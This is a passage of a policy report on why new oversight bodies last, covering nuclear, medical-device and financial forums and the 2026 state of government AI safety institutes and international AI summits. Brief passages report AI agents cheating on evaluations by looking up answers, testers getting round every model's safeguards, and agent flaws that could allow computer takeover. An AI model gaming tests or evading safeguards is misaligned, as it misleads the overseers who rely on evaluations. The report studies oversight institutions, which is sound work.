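INPO's effect on reactor safety is harder to establish. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after 1980, but the NRC also tightened its rules and the companies had commercial reasons to run their plants more reliably. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the problem in time. Because INPO keeps its grades secret, outsiders can't compare them with what later happened at each plant.

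The conditions were also unusual, because most electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost little by showing each other their weaknesses. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, another presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies compete and guard their technology. It also advised against putting the body inside the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, but the industry did so anyway. AI companies are more like oil companies than the electricity monopolies in how they compete and guard their technology.

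### Medical device regulators take over their own forum

By the early 1990s, a company that wanted to sell a heart valve or an X-ray machine in several countries had to prepare different paperwork for each. The regulators were well established, and standards committees were writing technical requirements for devices. But no organization brought the main regulators together to agree on what evidence to ask for.

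Medical device regulators and manufacturers from the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia set up the Global Harmonization Task Force, which first met in 1993. It had no legal powers and no permanent secretariat. Members took turns chairing it. Study groups of officials and industry staff drafted guidance on topics such as classifying devices by risk, auditing factories and reporting injuries. Manufacturers supplied experts whom regulators would otherwise have had to find themselves.

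Australia based much of its 2002 device law on the task force's model, and countries outside the group copied parts of it. The guidance was voluntary, but it became hard to discard because changing it could then mean changing national rules. This is close to Pratt's idea of deference, though here regulators were accepting guidance they had helped write.

In 2011, the regulators decided to create a forum of their own, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Brazil and China joined the discussions from the start, and the World Health Organization also took part. The task force closed at the end of 2012. Manufacturers lost their place on the governing committee, but they can still speak at open sessions and join some working groups.

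The change made sense for regulators who wanted to move from writing guidance to putting it into practice. Agencies that inspect companies can share confidential findings more easily when the companies aren't present. Several members later started a programme in which one factory audit can satisfy regulators in up to five countries, and Canada made that audit compulsory for many manufacturers in 2019. It would have been awkward for companies to help run such a scheme.

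This case falls between renaming and absorption, in the terms used for AI bodies. The task force ended and the industry lost its equal role, but the new forum kept the guidance on its website and has continued to revise it. The regulators lost very little from the closure, since they were the main users of the work and had decided to continue it themselves.

The IMDRF has since written guidance on software that counts as a medical device and, in 2025, on good practice in machine learning. An AI safety body that wants to work on medical systems will therefore find regulators who have their own definitions and have been meeting for years.

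### Financial officials use a crisis to enlarge their forum

The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 spread between countries and between parts of the financial system. The IMF, the World Bank and the OECD could all deal with financial stability, and separate committees already set standards for banks, insurers and securities markets. The G7 asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of Germany's central bank, what was missing. He concluded that each body could monitor its own sector, but none had enough information to judge risks across the whole system.

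According to the Bundesbank's *Financial Stability Board (FSB)*, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors set up the Financial Stability Forum in February 1999, based on Hans Tietmeyer's proposals. It first met that April and brought together finance ministries, central banks, supervisors and existing international bodies. The Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland housed its secretariat, which had only a handful of people. As E-IR explains, governments wanted senior officials to talk more frankly and widely than they could in formal organisations. The new forum added to the existing ones and didn't threaten to replace them.

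The forum also failed to prevent the crisis of 2008, but governments kept it rather than giving its work to the IMF, which had far more staff and nearly worldwide membership. According to the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2018), the leaders of the G20 called in November 2008 for the forum to take in more countries, and a consensus formed that it needed a stronger institutional basis. In April 2009, the leaders re-established it as the FSB, with a broader mandate.

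The crisis increased the need for the work the forum was set up to do. It also showed that a group centred on the G7 was too narrow, which governments could fix by inviting more members. They could do this within months because no treaty had created the forum. Governments changed an existing body before trying to create a new one, which fits the theory of Jupille and colleagues, though a crisis might have given them reason to start afresh.

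Supporters argued at the time that the FSB was uniquely suited to the task because it brought together the many national and international bodies that share responsibility for financial stability, a claim published by the G7 and G20 Research Groups. Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury secretary, went further and called it a "fourth pillar" of global economic governance, as Brookings reports. He overstated the standing of a small body without treaty powers, but he also showed other governments that the United States wanted it to last.

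Helleiner (2010) was more cautious. He thought the FSB would have to find ways to monitor and encourage compliance, win acceptance in non-member countries and clarify how it related to other organisations. If these tasks proved too hard, he expected it could still support cooperation in a more decentralised system. A body with a useful fallback like this can survive without achieving everything its founders promised.

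The FSB's permanent arrangements came later. According to its own history, G20 leaders asked in 2011 for a lasting organisational basis with more resources, and in 2013 the FSB became an association under Swiss law. It still relies on others to put its decisions into effect. It publishes a list of the world's most systemically important banks, using a method from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. National regulators then require the listed banks to hold more capital. Viola's *Orchestration by design* (2015) treats the G20's role in financial regulation as a case of orchestration.

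The forum survived under a new name and a wider mandate, and its work is in regular use. Its effect on safety is less certain. Credit Suisse was on the list of important banks and held extra capital, but it still had to be rescued in 2023.

### A forum that its neighbours turned down

The NETmundial Initiative fared very differently. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in 2013, Brazil hosted a large meeting on how the internet should be run. In November 2014, ICANN (which coordinates internet domain names), the World Economic Forum and Brazil's internet steering committee launched the initiative to carry on the meeting's work.

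The field already had many forums. The UN had held a yearly Internet Governance Forum since 2006, the International Telecommunication Union claimed part of the subject, and engineers' groups set the technical standards. The initiative's founders offered a council seat to the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports much of this technical work. It declined, partly because it doubted that the internet needed another central place for such discussions.

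The initiative's sponsors gave it money and staff time, and it built a website to match people with projects. But no regulator used its results, and no members depended on it. The head of ICANN, who had been its most prominent supporter, left his job in March 2016. The initiative ended that summer, when its council's first term expired and its main sponsors stopped supporting it, but the UN forum continued.

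Crowding probably contributed to NETmundial's failure, because the established groups already had their own meetings and saw little reason to share authority. The Financial Stability Forum also entered a crowded field, but its founders were the ministries and central banks whose cooperation it needed, and its members included the established groups. NETmundial's founders tried to recruit important established groups after announcing the plan, when a refusal was public and damaging.

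### Who would have missed them?

The four newcomers differed more in what they supplied, and to whom, than in how crowded their fields were.

| Newcomer | What the established bodies lacked | Who would have lost by its closure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Close knowledge of how crews ran their plants | The NRC, the insurer and the companies | Continues under its own name |
| Global Harmonization Task Force | Common guidance for several regulators | Manufacturers; regulators too, had they not continued the work | Regulators moved the work to their own forum |
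| Financial Stability Forum | A view across banking, insurance and securities | Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors | Governments enlarged and renamed it |
| NETmundial Initiative | Little that other forums did not claim to provide | Mainly its sponsors | Ended in 2016 |

A new body needs users who would lose by its closure and can also pay for it, protect it or block the decision to close it. Having many users isn't enough. The Mixed Courts of Egypt, which Jupille and colleagues describe as the first international tribunals for commercial disputes, opened in 1876 and were handling nearly 24,000 cases a year by the mid-1920s. They closed in 1949 because a 1937 treaty had set an end date for the special legal position of foreigners in Egypt. The merchants who used the courts couldn't keep them open against a government that wanted its own judges to have full authority.

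Regulators take years to come to depend on a new body's work. The NRC endorsed INPO's training system more than five years after INPO began, and Australia adopted the device guidance about nine years after the task force first met. An AI safety institute that has tested models for two or three years may be useful to many officials, but until a regulator writes its tests into a rule, a minister can close it with little disruption. The dependence can also end if a regulator hires enough people to run the tests itself. It may then take over the work, as the device regulators did when they dropped the industry from their forum. The Global Partnership on AI similarly merged into the OECD's AI work, though its host was an international secretariat rather than a regulator.

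Accidents and crises also mattered because they showed governments or companies that the old arrangements had failed. INPO began after a reactor accident, and financial crises preceded both the creation and the expansion of the Financial Stability Forum. Governments set up the first AI safety institutes in 2023 without a comparable disaster, mostly because of harms they expected. According to the theory of institutional choice, that makes it easier for a later government to decide that existing agencies are good enough.

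A serious objection to drawing lessons from INPO, the device forums and the FSB is that people know about them because they lasted or left a successor. Researchers and officials also return to them as models, so failures in the same fields get less attention. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because one can find someone who would have missed almost any surviving organisation and can explain any closure by saying that the organisation's users were too few or too weak.

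NETmundial is only weak evidence because it is a single failure, well documented for a failed forum, and internet governance is less tightly regulated than nuclear power or banking. The sponsor's departure may also have mattered more than the lack of users, and one case isn't enough to separate the two effects.

The INPO case is somewhat stronger evidence than an account that infers reliance from survival, because the regulator and the insurer both relied on INPO before the 1990 court ruling threatened its place in training. A proper test would list every body founded in a regulated field over a given period, including obscure ones. For each, researchers would record which regulators, insurers or ministries depended on its work after five years, and only then check whether it still existed after fifteen.

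## What has happened to the government AI safety institutes?

The British and American AI safety institutes both still existed in December 2026, under new names. The British institute has a growing budget and has worked for prime ministers from both main parties. The American one lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing its research. In both countries, companies still decide whether the government may test a model before release.

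### Britain: a narrower mandate and more money

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, a trade association's copy of the announcement, calls the change a "reset". The institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse.

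The institute's language changed more than its work did. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, and its early tests support this, since most dealt with cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, and ways around a model's safeguards. It had also studied AI's wider effects on society, which fitted the new name less well. The AI company Anthropic said in the same announcement that it would keep working closely with the institute.

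In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised the institute an extra £120 million in the budget in October, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. The size of the annual increase depends on how many years the money has to cover. The same package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats. The institute already tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, so the two will have to agree on how to divide the work.

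The institute's leadership has changed more than its work, though several of the people are familiar. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026) and also took a post advising a government AI taskforce. Henry de Zoete, who advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI when the institute began, now directs it with Nate Burnikell under a Labour government. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister's office published the two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Few research teams of this size write to the prime minister under their own name, though the letter's publication doesn't prove that anybody acted on it.

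The ministry around the institute has been less stable. DSIT, the science and technology department, turned an executive agency, Building Digital UK, into one of its own directorates, with the UK Space Agency to follow in April 2026, according to its annual report for 2025–26. Both agencies had more formal independence than the institute, which has always been part of the ministry, so a minister who wanted to fold the institute's teams into an ordinary directorate would have a recent precedent. By October 2026, the government was publishing Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) under the names of the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

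### The United States: three names in three years

The American institute began under President Biden in NIST, the standards agency. Much of its work came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute's first director left soon afterwards. In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship. According to MeriTalk, the centre survived the change of administration, but with a different name and mission statement.

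The US centre got its third name in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. For now, the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one.

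The mandate has changed substantially. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its job is to compare American systems with those of rival countries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. But it still signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, which were central to the original institute's work.

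The testing even expanded for a time. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the institute in August 2024. In May 2026, the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match its new instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would hide. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests may take place in classified facilities.

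The centre did all this on an allocation of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre now has agreements with five companies, up from two in 2024, when Congress set aside up to the same amount.

The Commerce Department then hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments. In late November, the latest assessment on its web page was still a study of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

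The White House has also been bringing the centre closer to itself. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had already invited to help manage the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass a company. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and both outcomes are possible.

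NIST also set up a consortium around the original institute in February 2024. More than 200 companies, universities and campaign groups were to help develop guidelines for testing AI. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement, which removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness and added a request to help reduce "ideological bias". NIST's current list of the centre's tasks does not include the consortium, and there is less public evidence of its work than of the tests.

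By the definitions used here, the British institute continues under a new name with its main function intact. The American centre is harder to classify. It had published within the past year, so it wasn't dormant, and its tests may have continued in private. But if its senior staff work for the White House while NIST's director nominally heads it, little may remain in the centre itself. That would be a form of absorption, by the White House rather than NIST.

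### Who uses the tests?

AI companies are the most direct users of the institutes' work. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic has described similar work with both bodies on its own safeguards. These are the companies' own accounts, and the companies had reason to advertise their cooperation, but the accounts describe specific faults and repairs.

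The British institute's results also give ministers information that doesn't depend on the companies' marketing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from around 10% in early 2024. Testers also found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, although on some newer models it took them hours instead of minutes.

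Government demand for the tests grew in 2026. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models that October, after working with developers and the US government. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced this in a speech about protecting public services and preparing for serious incidents. So the 2026 evaluations had at least two sets of users: companies that can repair a model before or after release, and a government deciding how to defend its own systems. It is much harder to tell which decisions the evaluations changed. The government was extending two pilot projects that had found over a thousand possible weaknesses in its computer systems, but it might have done so without the evaluations.

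In the United States, the centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST says that the centre will support evaluations when the government buys AI for USAi, a platform that gives civil servants access to commercial models. This could do a lot to help the centre survive, because a purchasing office that had made a test part of its routine would notice if the test stopped, much as the nuclear insurer would have noticed the loss of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The agreement is too recent to tell whether the General Services Administration has made such tests part of its routine.

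None of these users can make a company wait for the results. NIST describes the aim of its agreements as "voluntary product improvements", and no company has given either body the right to block a release.

### Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore

Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which runs professional exams and works on cybersecurity. Several ministries jointly steer it. It first published guides for businesses, including one on what to look for when evaluating an AI system and another on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. In December 2025, the government said it would double the staff, then about 30, and eventually bring the institute close to the size of Britain's. By then Japan had had three prime ministers since the institute opened, although all three came from the same party.

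Canada announced its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The industry ministry runs it, but much of the research takes place elsewhere, through grants from the research organisation CIFAR and projects at the National Research Council. This lets a small office start work quickly with researchers who already have jobs. It also means the office could close while most of the researchers carried on under other grants.

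South Korea opened its institute in the same month, inside a large state laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and parliament impeached him. During this crisis, parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and allows, but does not require, the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. An opposition politician won the presidency in June 2025. The broad support for the act probably helped the institute through this difficult start.

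In 2024, Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million in public money and already did research on testing and trust in digital systems. It has joined other institutes in testing how models behave in several languages, including some that American developers pay little attention to. For a small country, adding a role to a centre that had researchers and a grant cost much less than founding a new one.

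### Does the host matter?

| Institute | Host | What the host did before | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Science ministry | Policy and research funding, no testing of AI models | No law of its own |
| United States | NIST, a standards agency | Measurement, technology evaluations, work with standards committees | No law of its own; a bill is pending |
| Japan | Information-technology agency | Exams, cybersecurity, guidance for business | No law of its own at founding |
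| Canada | Industry ministry, with two research bodies | Industrial policy and research | No law of its own at founding |
| South Korea | State research laboratory | Electronics and telecommunications research | AI Basic Act, from January 2026 |
| Singapore | University research centre | Research on trust in digital systems | No law of its own at founding |

The British and American institutes seem to have followed the same pattern as the EU's open method of coordination (OMC), which got its own staff in education but was given to an existing committee in research. No British ministry had a routine for testing AI models, so the British institute built one, with its own recruits, software and name. The American institute remained a small unit in NIST, a large agency that had evaluated technologies such as speech and face recognition for decades and had published a framework for managing AI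 risks in January 2023.

An agency that hosts a new institute can also start doing the institute's work itself. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that uses exclusive data to grade how well models perform in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Grading performance is different from looking for dangerous abilities, and the programme may end up helping the centre. But NIST now has two groups evaluating AI models, which Congress might see as duplication if it wanted to save money.

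The OMC contrast is a poor guide in several ways, though. The American centre was small because Congress gave it $10 million, not because of NIST's established procedures. Its troubles came from a commerce secretary and a White House that wanted control of it, rather than from its host losing interest, which was the danger for the research process in Brussels.

An old host also turned out to offer only partial protection. NIST's payroll and legal basis helped the centre outlast Biden's presidency, as the OMC account would predict, but they did not protect a director whom the department wanted to fire. An American agency answers to one president, whereas the Brussels committee answered to more than a dozen governments, none of which could remove its chair or rewrite its tasks alone.

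Britain's institute survived the 2024 change of governing party without much trouble, even though it had no long-established host agency to protect it. This may be partly for the reason Gornitzka gave for education: by the time its sponsors left, the institute had staff, routines and users with an interest in keeping it. But it hasn't yet faced a government that dislikes it. Sunak's successors wanted to be seen to lead on AI, and a smaller institute might have done as well under them.

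The research centres have no close equivalent in the OMC. A laboratory or university can lend a new institute scientists and equipment immediately, and it is somewhat removed from daily politics. But it also has other work, so if the government's grant ended, the scientists in Singapore or South Korea could return to their earlier research without anyone having to announce a closure.

### Do the institutes repeat what standards bodies do?

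Araujo and colleagues' worry about duplication applies to the American centre, because NIST has its own legal duty to develop AI standards and guidance. The bill to put the centre into law would require its director to avoid "unnecessary duplication" of that work. American laws often contain such clauses, so this one isn't evidence that anybody has found duplication.

Defenders of the institutes reply that the institutes supply measurements the standards bodies don't have. A committee of volunteers from 30 countries can agree on how to document a test, but it can't ask a company for an unreleased model with the safeguards removed, and few of its members would have the security clearance to study the results. International standards also tend to take about three years to write, and a model can be released and retired in less time.

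Measurements can also show that a test is broken before anyone writes it into a standard. The American centre has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, for example by finding the answers online instead of solving the problem. A standard that relied on such a test would reward the models that cheat best. Discovering this requires people to run the test on real models and read the records, and the institutes have staff to do that.

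This reply is convincing on testing but less so on written guidance, where an institute and a standards agency can easily produce similar documents. It also depends on the measurements reaching the people who write standards, since a committee in Geneva cannot use an assessment that the American centre does not share.

Documented cases in which an institute's work entered a formal standard are rare. Much of what exists is guidance:

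- The American centre contributes to NIST's AI 800 series. One of these documents, AI 800-4, draws on workshops and a literature review to set out current practice and problems in monitoring AI systems after release. It describes what people do and requires nothing of them.
- In 2024, Japan's institute worked with NIST on a comparison of Japan's AI guidelines for business with NIST's risk framework, so that a company following one could see how far it already met the other.
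- The purchasing agreement with the General Services Administration could turn the centre's tests into a condition for selling to the government, which for many companies would matter more than a published standard.

The clearest British contribution to a standard came from work led by DSIT's cybersecurity officials and the National Cyber Security Centre, not by the institute. In January 2025, the government published a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI. ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, based a technical specification on it that April and later a full European standard. The officials and the centre had dealt with ETSI for years and had already taken a code for internet-connected devices through the same process.

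The institutes know things about advanced models that standards committees would find useful, but there is no settled procedure for passing them on. On the present evidence, this is a bigger problem than duplication. In Pratt's terms, technical expertise protects a body best when an organisation with legal power defers to it, and so far the institutes have mostly persuaded companies and ministers.

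### Access by permission

Leading AI companies promised Britain's AI safety institute access to their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, that most had still not provided it. Access has since improved a great deal, though the companies can still withdraw it.

The US government has made voluntary participation official policy. An executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

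Companies have reasons to cooperate. They get free testing from people with access to classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and they can tell customers and legislators that a government has examined the product. Voluntary testing also suits companies that would prefer not to have a regulator. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. Such backing helps a small office survive, but it may make the office reluctant to publish damaging results about a company that can stop taking part.

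The British institute faces a similar dilemma. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps the country in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems, but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. Companies show it unreleased models partly because it can't punish them. If Parliament gave it powers of inspection, it would no longer need their goodwill, but their engineers would probably speak to it less openly, as happened in the EU's research groups once those groups began to draft recommendations.

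Ministers can withdraw their support just as easily. Renaming the American centre twice, replacing its mission and firing its director required no vote in Congress. In Britain the same freedom has so far helped the institute, because ministers could raise its budget within weeks of a scare. The AI incidents of 2026 increased demand for testing in both countries, but they led to more money in Britain and a struggle over control in the United States.

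### Would a law protect them?

A bill in the House of Representatives would give the American centre a legal basis. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously backed H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the commerce secretary to maintain a centre in NIST, with a director who could send advice directly to the National Security Council. The centre would be called the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name.

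The bill would leave most of the centre's weaknesses in place. Testing would remain voluntary, and the director would have no power to make or enforce rules. The centre could not publish information from a company without its consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's activities. Publishing the evaluations would be optional, so the centre could legally continue the silence that Congress complained about in August. The secretary could study whether to move the centre out of NIST or make it a separate agency.

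Funding is another difficulty. The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice the current amount, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit of 15 experts the centre could hire outside the usual civil service rules. The committee's chairman, Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be higher still. The House Science Committee's record shows that members also gave the centre the added task of tracking how far AI systems carry out AI research by themselves.

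The section of law that creates the centre would also expire after five years. That is long enough to get past the next presidential election, and a fixed date forces Congress to review whether the centre is any good. But it also means that opponents could close the centre just by preventing a vote to renew it.

By mid-September, neither this bill nor the others in its package had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In the Senate, two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a bill on AI standards in February, *S. 3952* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. More than two dozen House members from both parties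 have formed a caucus on AI safety, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A new version would therefore have supporters, though they may want a stronger bill.

In November 2024, Kyle said he planned to make Britain's institute an independent statutory body and to turn the companies' promises into legal duties. Two years later, WAM reported that ministers were still "examining stronger legal protections", and the institute still described itself as a research organisation within a ministry. South Korea has already given its institute, which is a year younger, a basis in law.

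A law requiring testing might not help the existing institute. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026. It would require reviews of the most powerful models before release. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but developers would have to give their models to the National Security Agency, the country's electronic intelligence service. The agency has far more staff and money than the institute, and its findings would carry legal weight. If the bill passed, the government would test models more thoroughly than it does now, but it could lose its main reason for keeping the institute.

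## What has happened to the international AI forums?

The main international AI forums were all still in use in some form in December 2026. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) had lost its separate organisation, and the summits and the institutes' network had dropped "safety" from their names. The newest forum, between the United States and China, had held only one confirmed session. Unlike institutes, most international forums have no director for a minister to fire and little budget to cut. They end when members stop attending, but they can also continue for years while members discuss something else.

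### The summits kept going but changed the subject

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The governments also backed a scientific report on those risks, but they didn't set up a secretariat. Each host pays for its summit, organises it with its own officials and chooses the programme, so a new host can change the subject without much negotiation.

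South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024 and put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU still agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the next summit in France. China took part but did not sign the agreement.

The governments that met in Paris in February 2025 did not agree on any thresholds. France called its event the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to jobs, culture, investment and AI in the public interest. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. About 60 countries and organisations signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain, which had started the summit series, complained that the statement was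 unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

India renamed the event again, as the AI Impact Summit, and held it in New Delhi in February 2026. Safe and trusted AI was one of its seven themes. More than 80 countries signed the declaration, this time including the United States and Britain, though an American official told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The number of signatures rose as the declarations committed governments to less, but also because India and France invited far more countries than Britain had.

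Switzerland's environment minister, Albert Rösti, announced that the country will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that Fabiola Gianotti, who used to run the physics laboratory CERN, will be in charge, with a budget of nearly 6 million francs. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) calls the budget modest compared with those of earlier summits. The Swiss themes are innovation and trust, and the aim is a joint declaration that governments would develop further in 2028, when the United Arab Emirates will host. Rösti would leave most AI rules to companies.

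Measured against their own past, as Gray proposes, the summits are slowing down, though a list of years does not show it. The gaps between opening days were about six and a half months, then nearly nine, then twelve, and the gap before Geneva will be sixteen. The summits are clearly not dormant, since they have a date, a budget and a host for the year after.

### GPAI gained a permanent home

Canada and France proposed GPAI in 2018 to bring governments and AI experts together. The OECD housed its secretariat from the launch in 2020, and research centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts' projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. By 2023 GPAI had 29 members, which held their own yearly summit. Many of the same governments also belonged to the OECD, which had its own AI committee and network of experts.

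In July 2024, again in New Delhi, the members of GPAI and the OECD agreed to combine their AI work under the name GPAI. The combined group had 44 countries at the time, made up of the OECD's members and several others, including India, Brazil, Serbia and Singapore. Countries outside the OECD take part on equal terms. The experts from both groups joined one community under the OECD.

The merger of GPAI into the OECD counts as absorption under this report's definitions, although the GPAI name is still in use. GPAI no longer has a separate organisation that could disagree with the OECD or leave it. In return, its work has a host with permanent staff, regular contributions from member states and a founding treaty from 1960. The merger also ended an arrangement in which officials from the same ministries attended parallel meetings on similar subjects, even though both secretariats were in the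 OECD.

The summits, by contrast, kept their public identity, their attendees and their rotating hosts, but not the purpose that had brought governments to Bletchley. An official who had worked on dangerous capabilities for Bletchley would have had much less to do in Paris. The working groups in the EU's education process also changed topics over the years, but they continued to compare national education policies throughout.

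Being absorbed by the OECD didn't make GPAI influential. Roberts and colleagues had found little progress in it before the merger, and a permanent host can't make members agree. OECD governments could also let the experts' projects shrink from one work programme to the next without announcing it, much as CREST could have dropped the OMC from its agenda. But OECD staff could continue the projects even if the GPAI name were dropped, whereas the summ​it declarations would be of little use by themselves if nobody hosted another summit. The main things left for safety would be the institutes' network and the scientific report, two offshoots of the summits that have homes elsewhere.

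### The institutes' network dropped "safety"

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement (2024), the network described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks of advanced AI. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement that led to the network but were not founding members.

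Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government presented the change as a return to the group's long-term priorities. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) emphasized the removal of "safety". The British and American institutes had already removed the word from their names, and the neutral title probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

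The network's latest confirmed meeting took place in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference. All ten founding members still belonged, and nobody had joined. Neither China nor India was a member, although India had hosted a summit five months earlier. The network has no budget of its own, so it makes sense to save money by meeting at a conference that many of the institutes' researchers would attend anyway.

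In Seoul the network also had something to publish. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, describes the first guidance that the members have agreed on. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test AI models, and covers four parts of the work:

- deciding what a test is meant to find out, and choosing benchmarks that fit
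- making results comparable, both in how testers run the model and in how they score its answers
- drawing out the model's best performance on the abilities in question, which testers call elicitation
- keeping proper logs and finding bugs in the test itself

Two institutes can report very different results for the same model if their testing methods aren't comparable. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of 20%. Another that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will record about 89%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8^10, or roughly 11%. Ministers who read only these two figures would think the institutes had tested different models.

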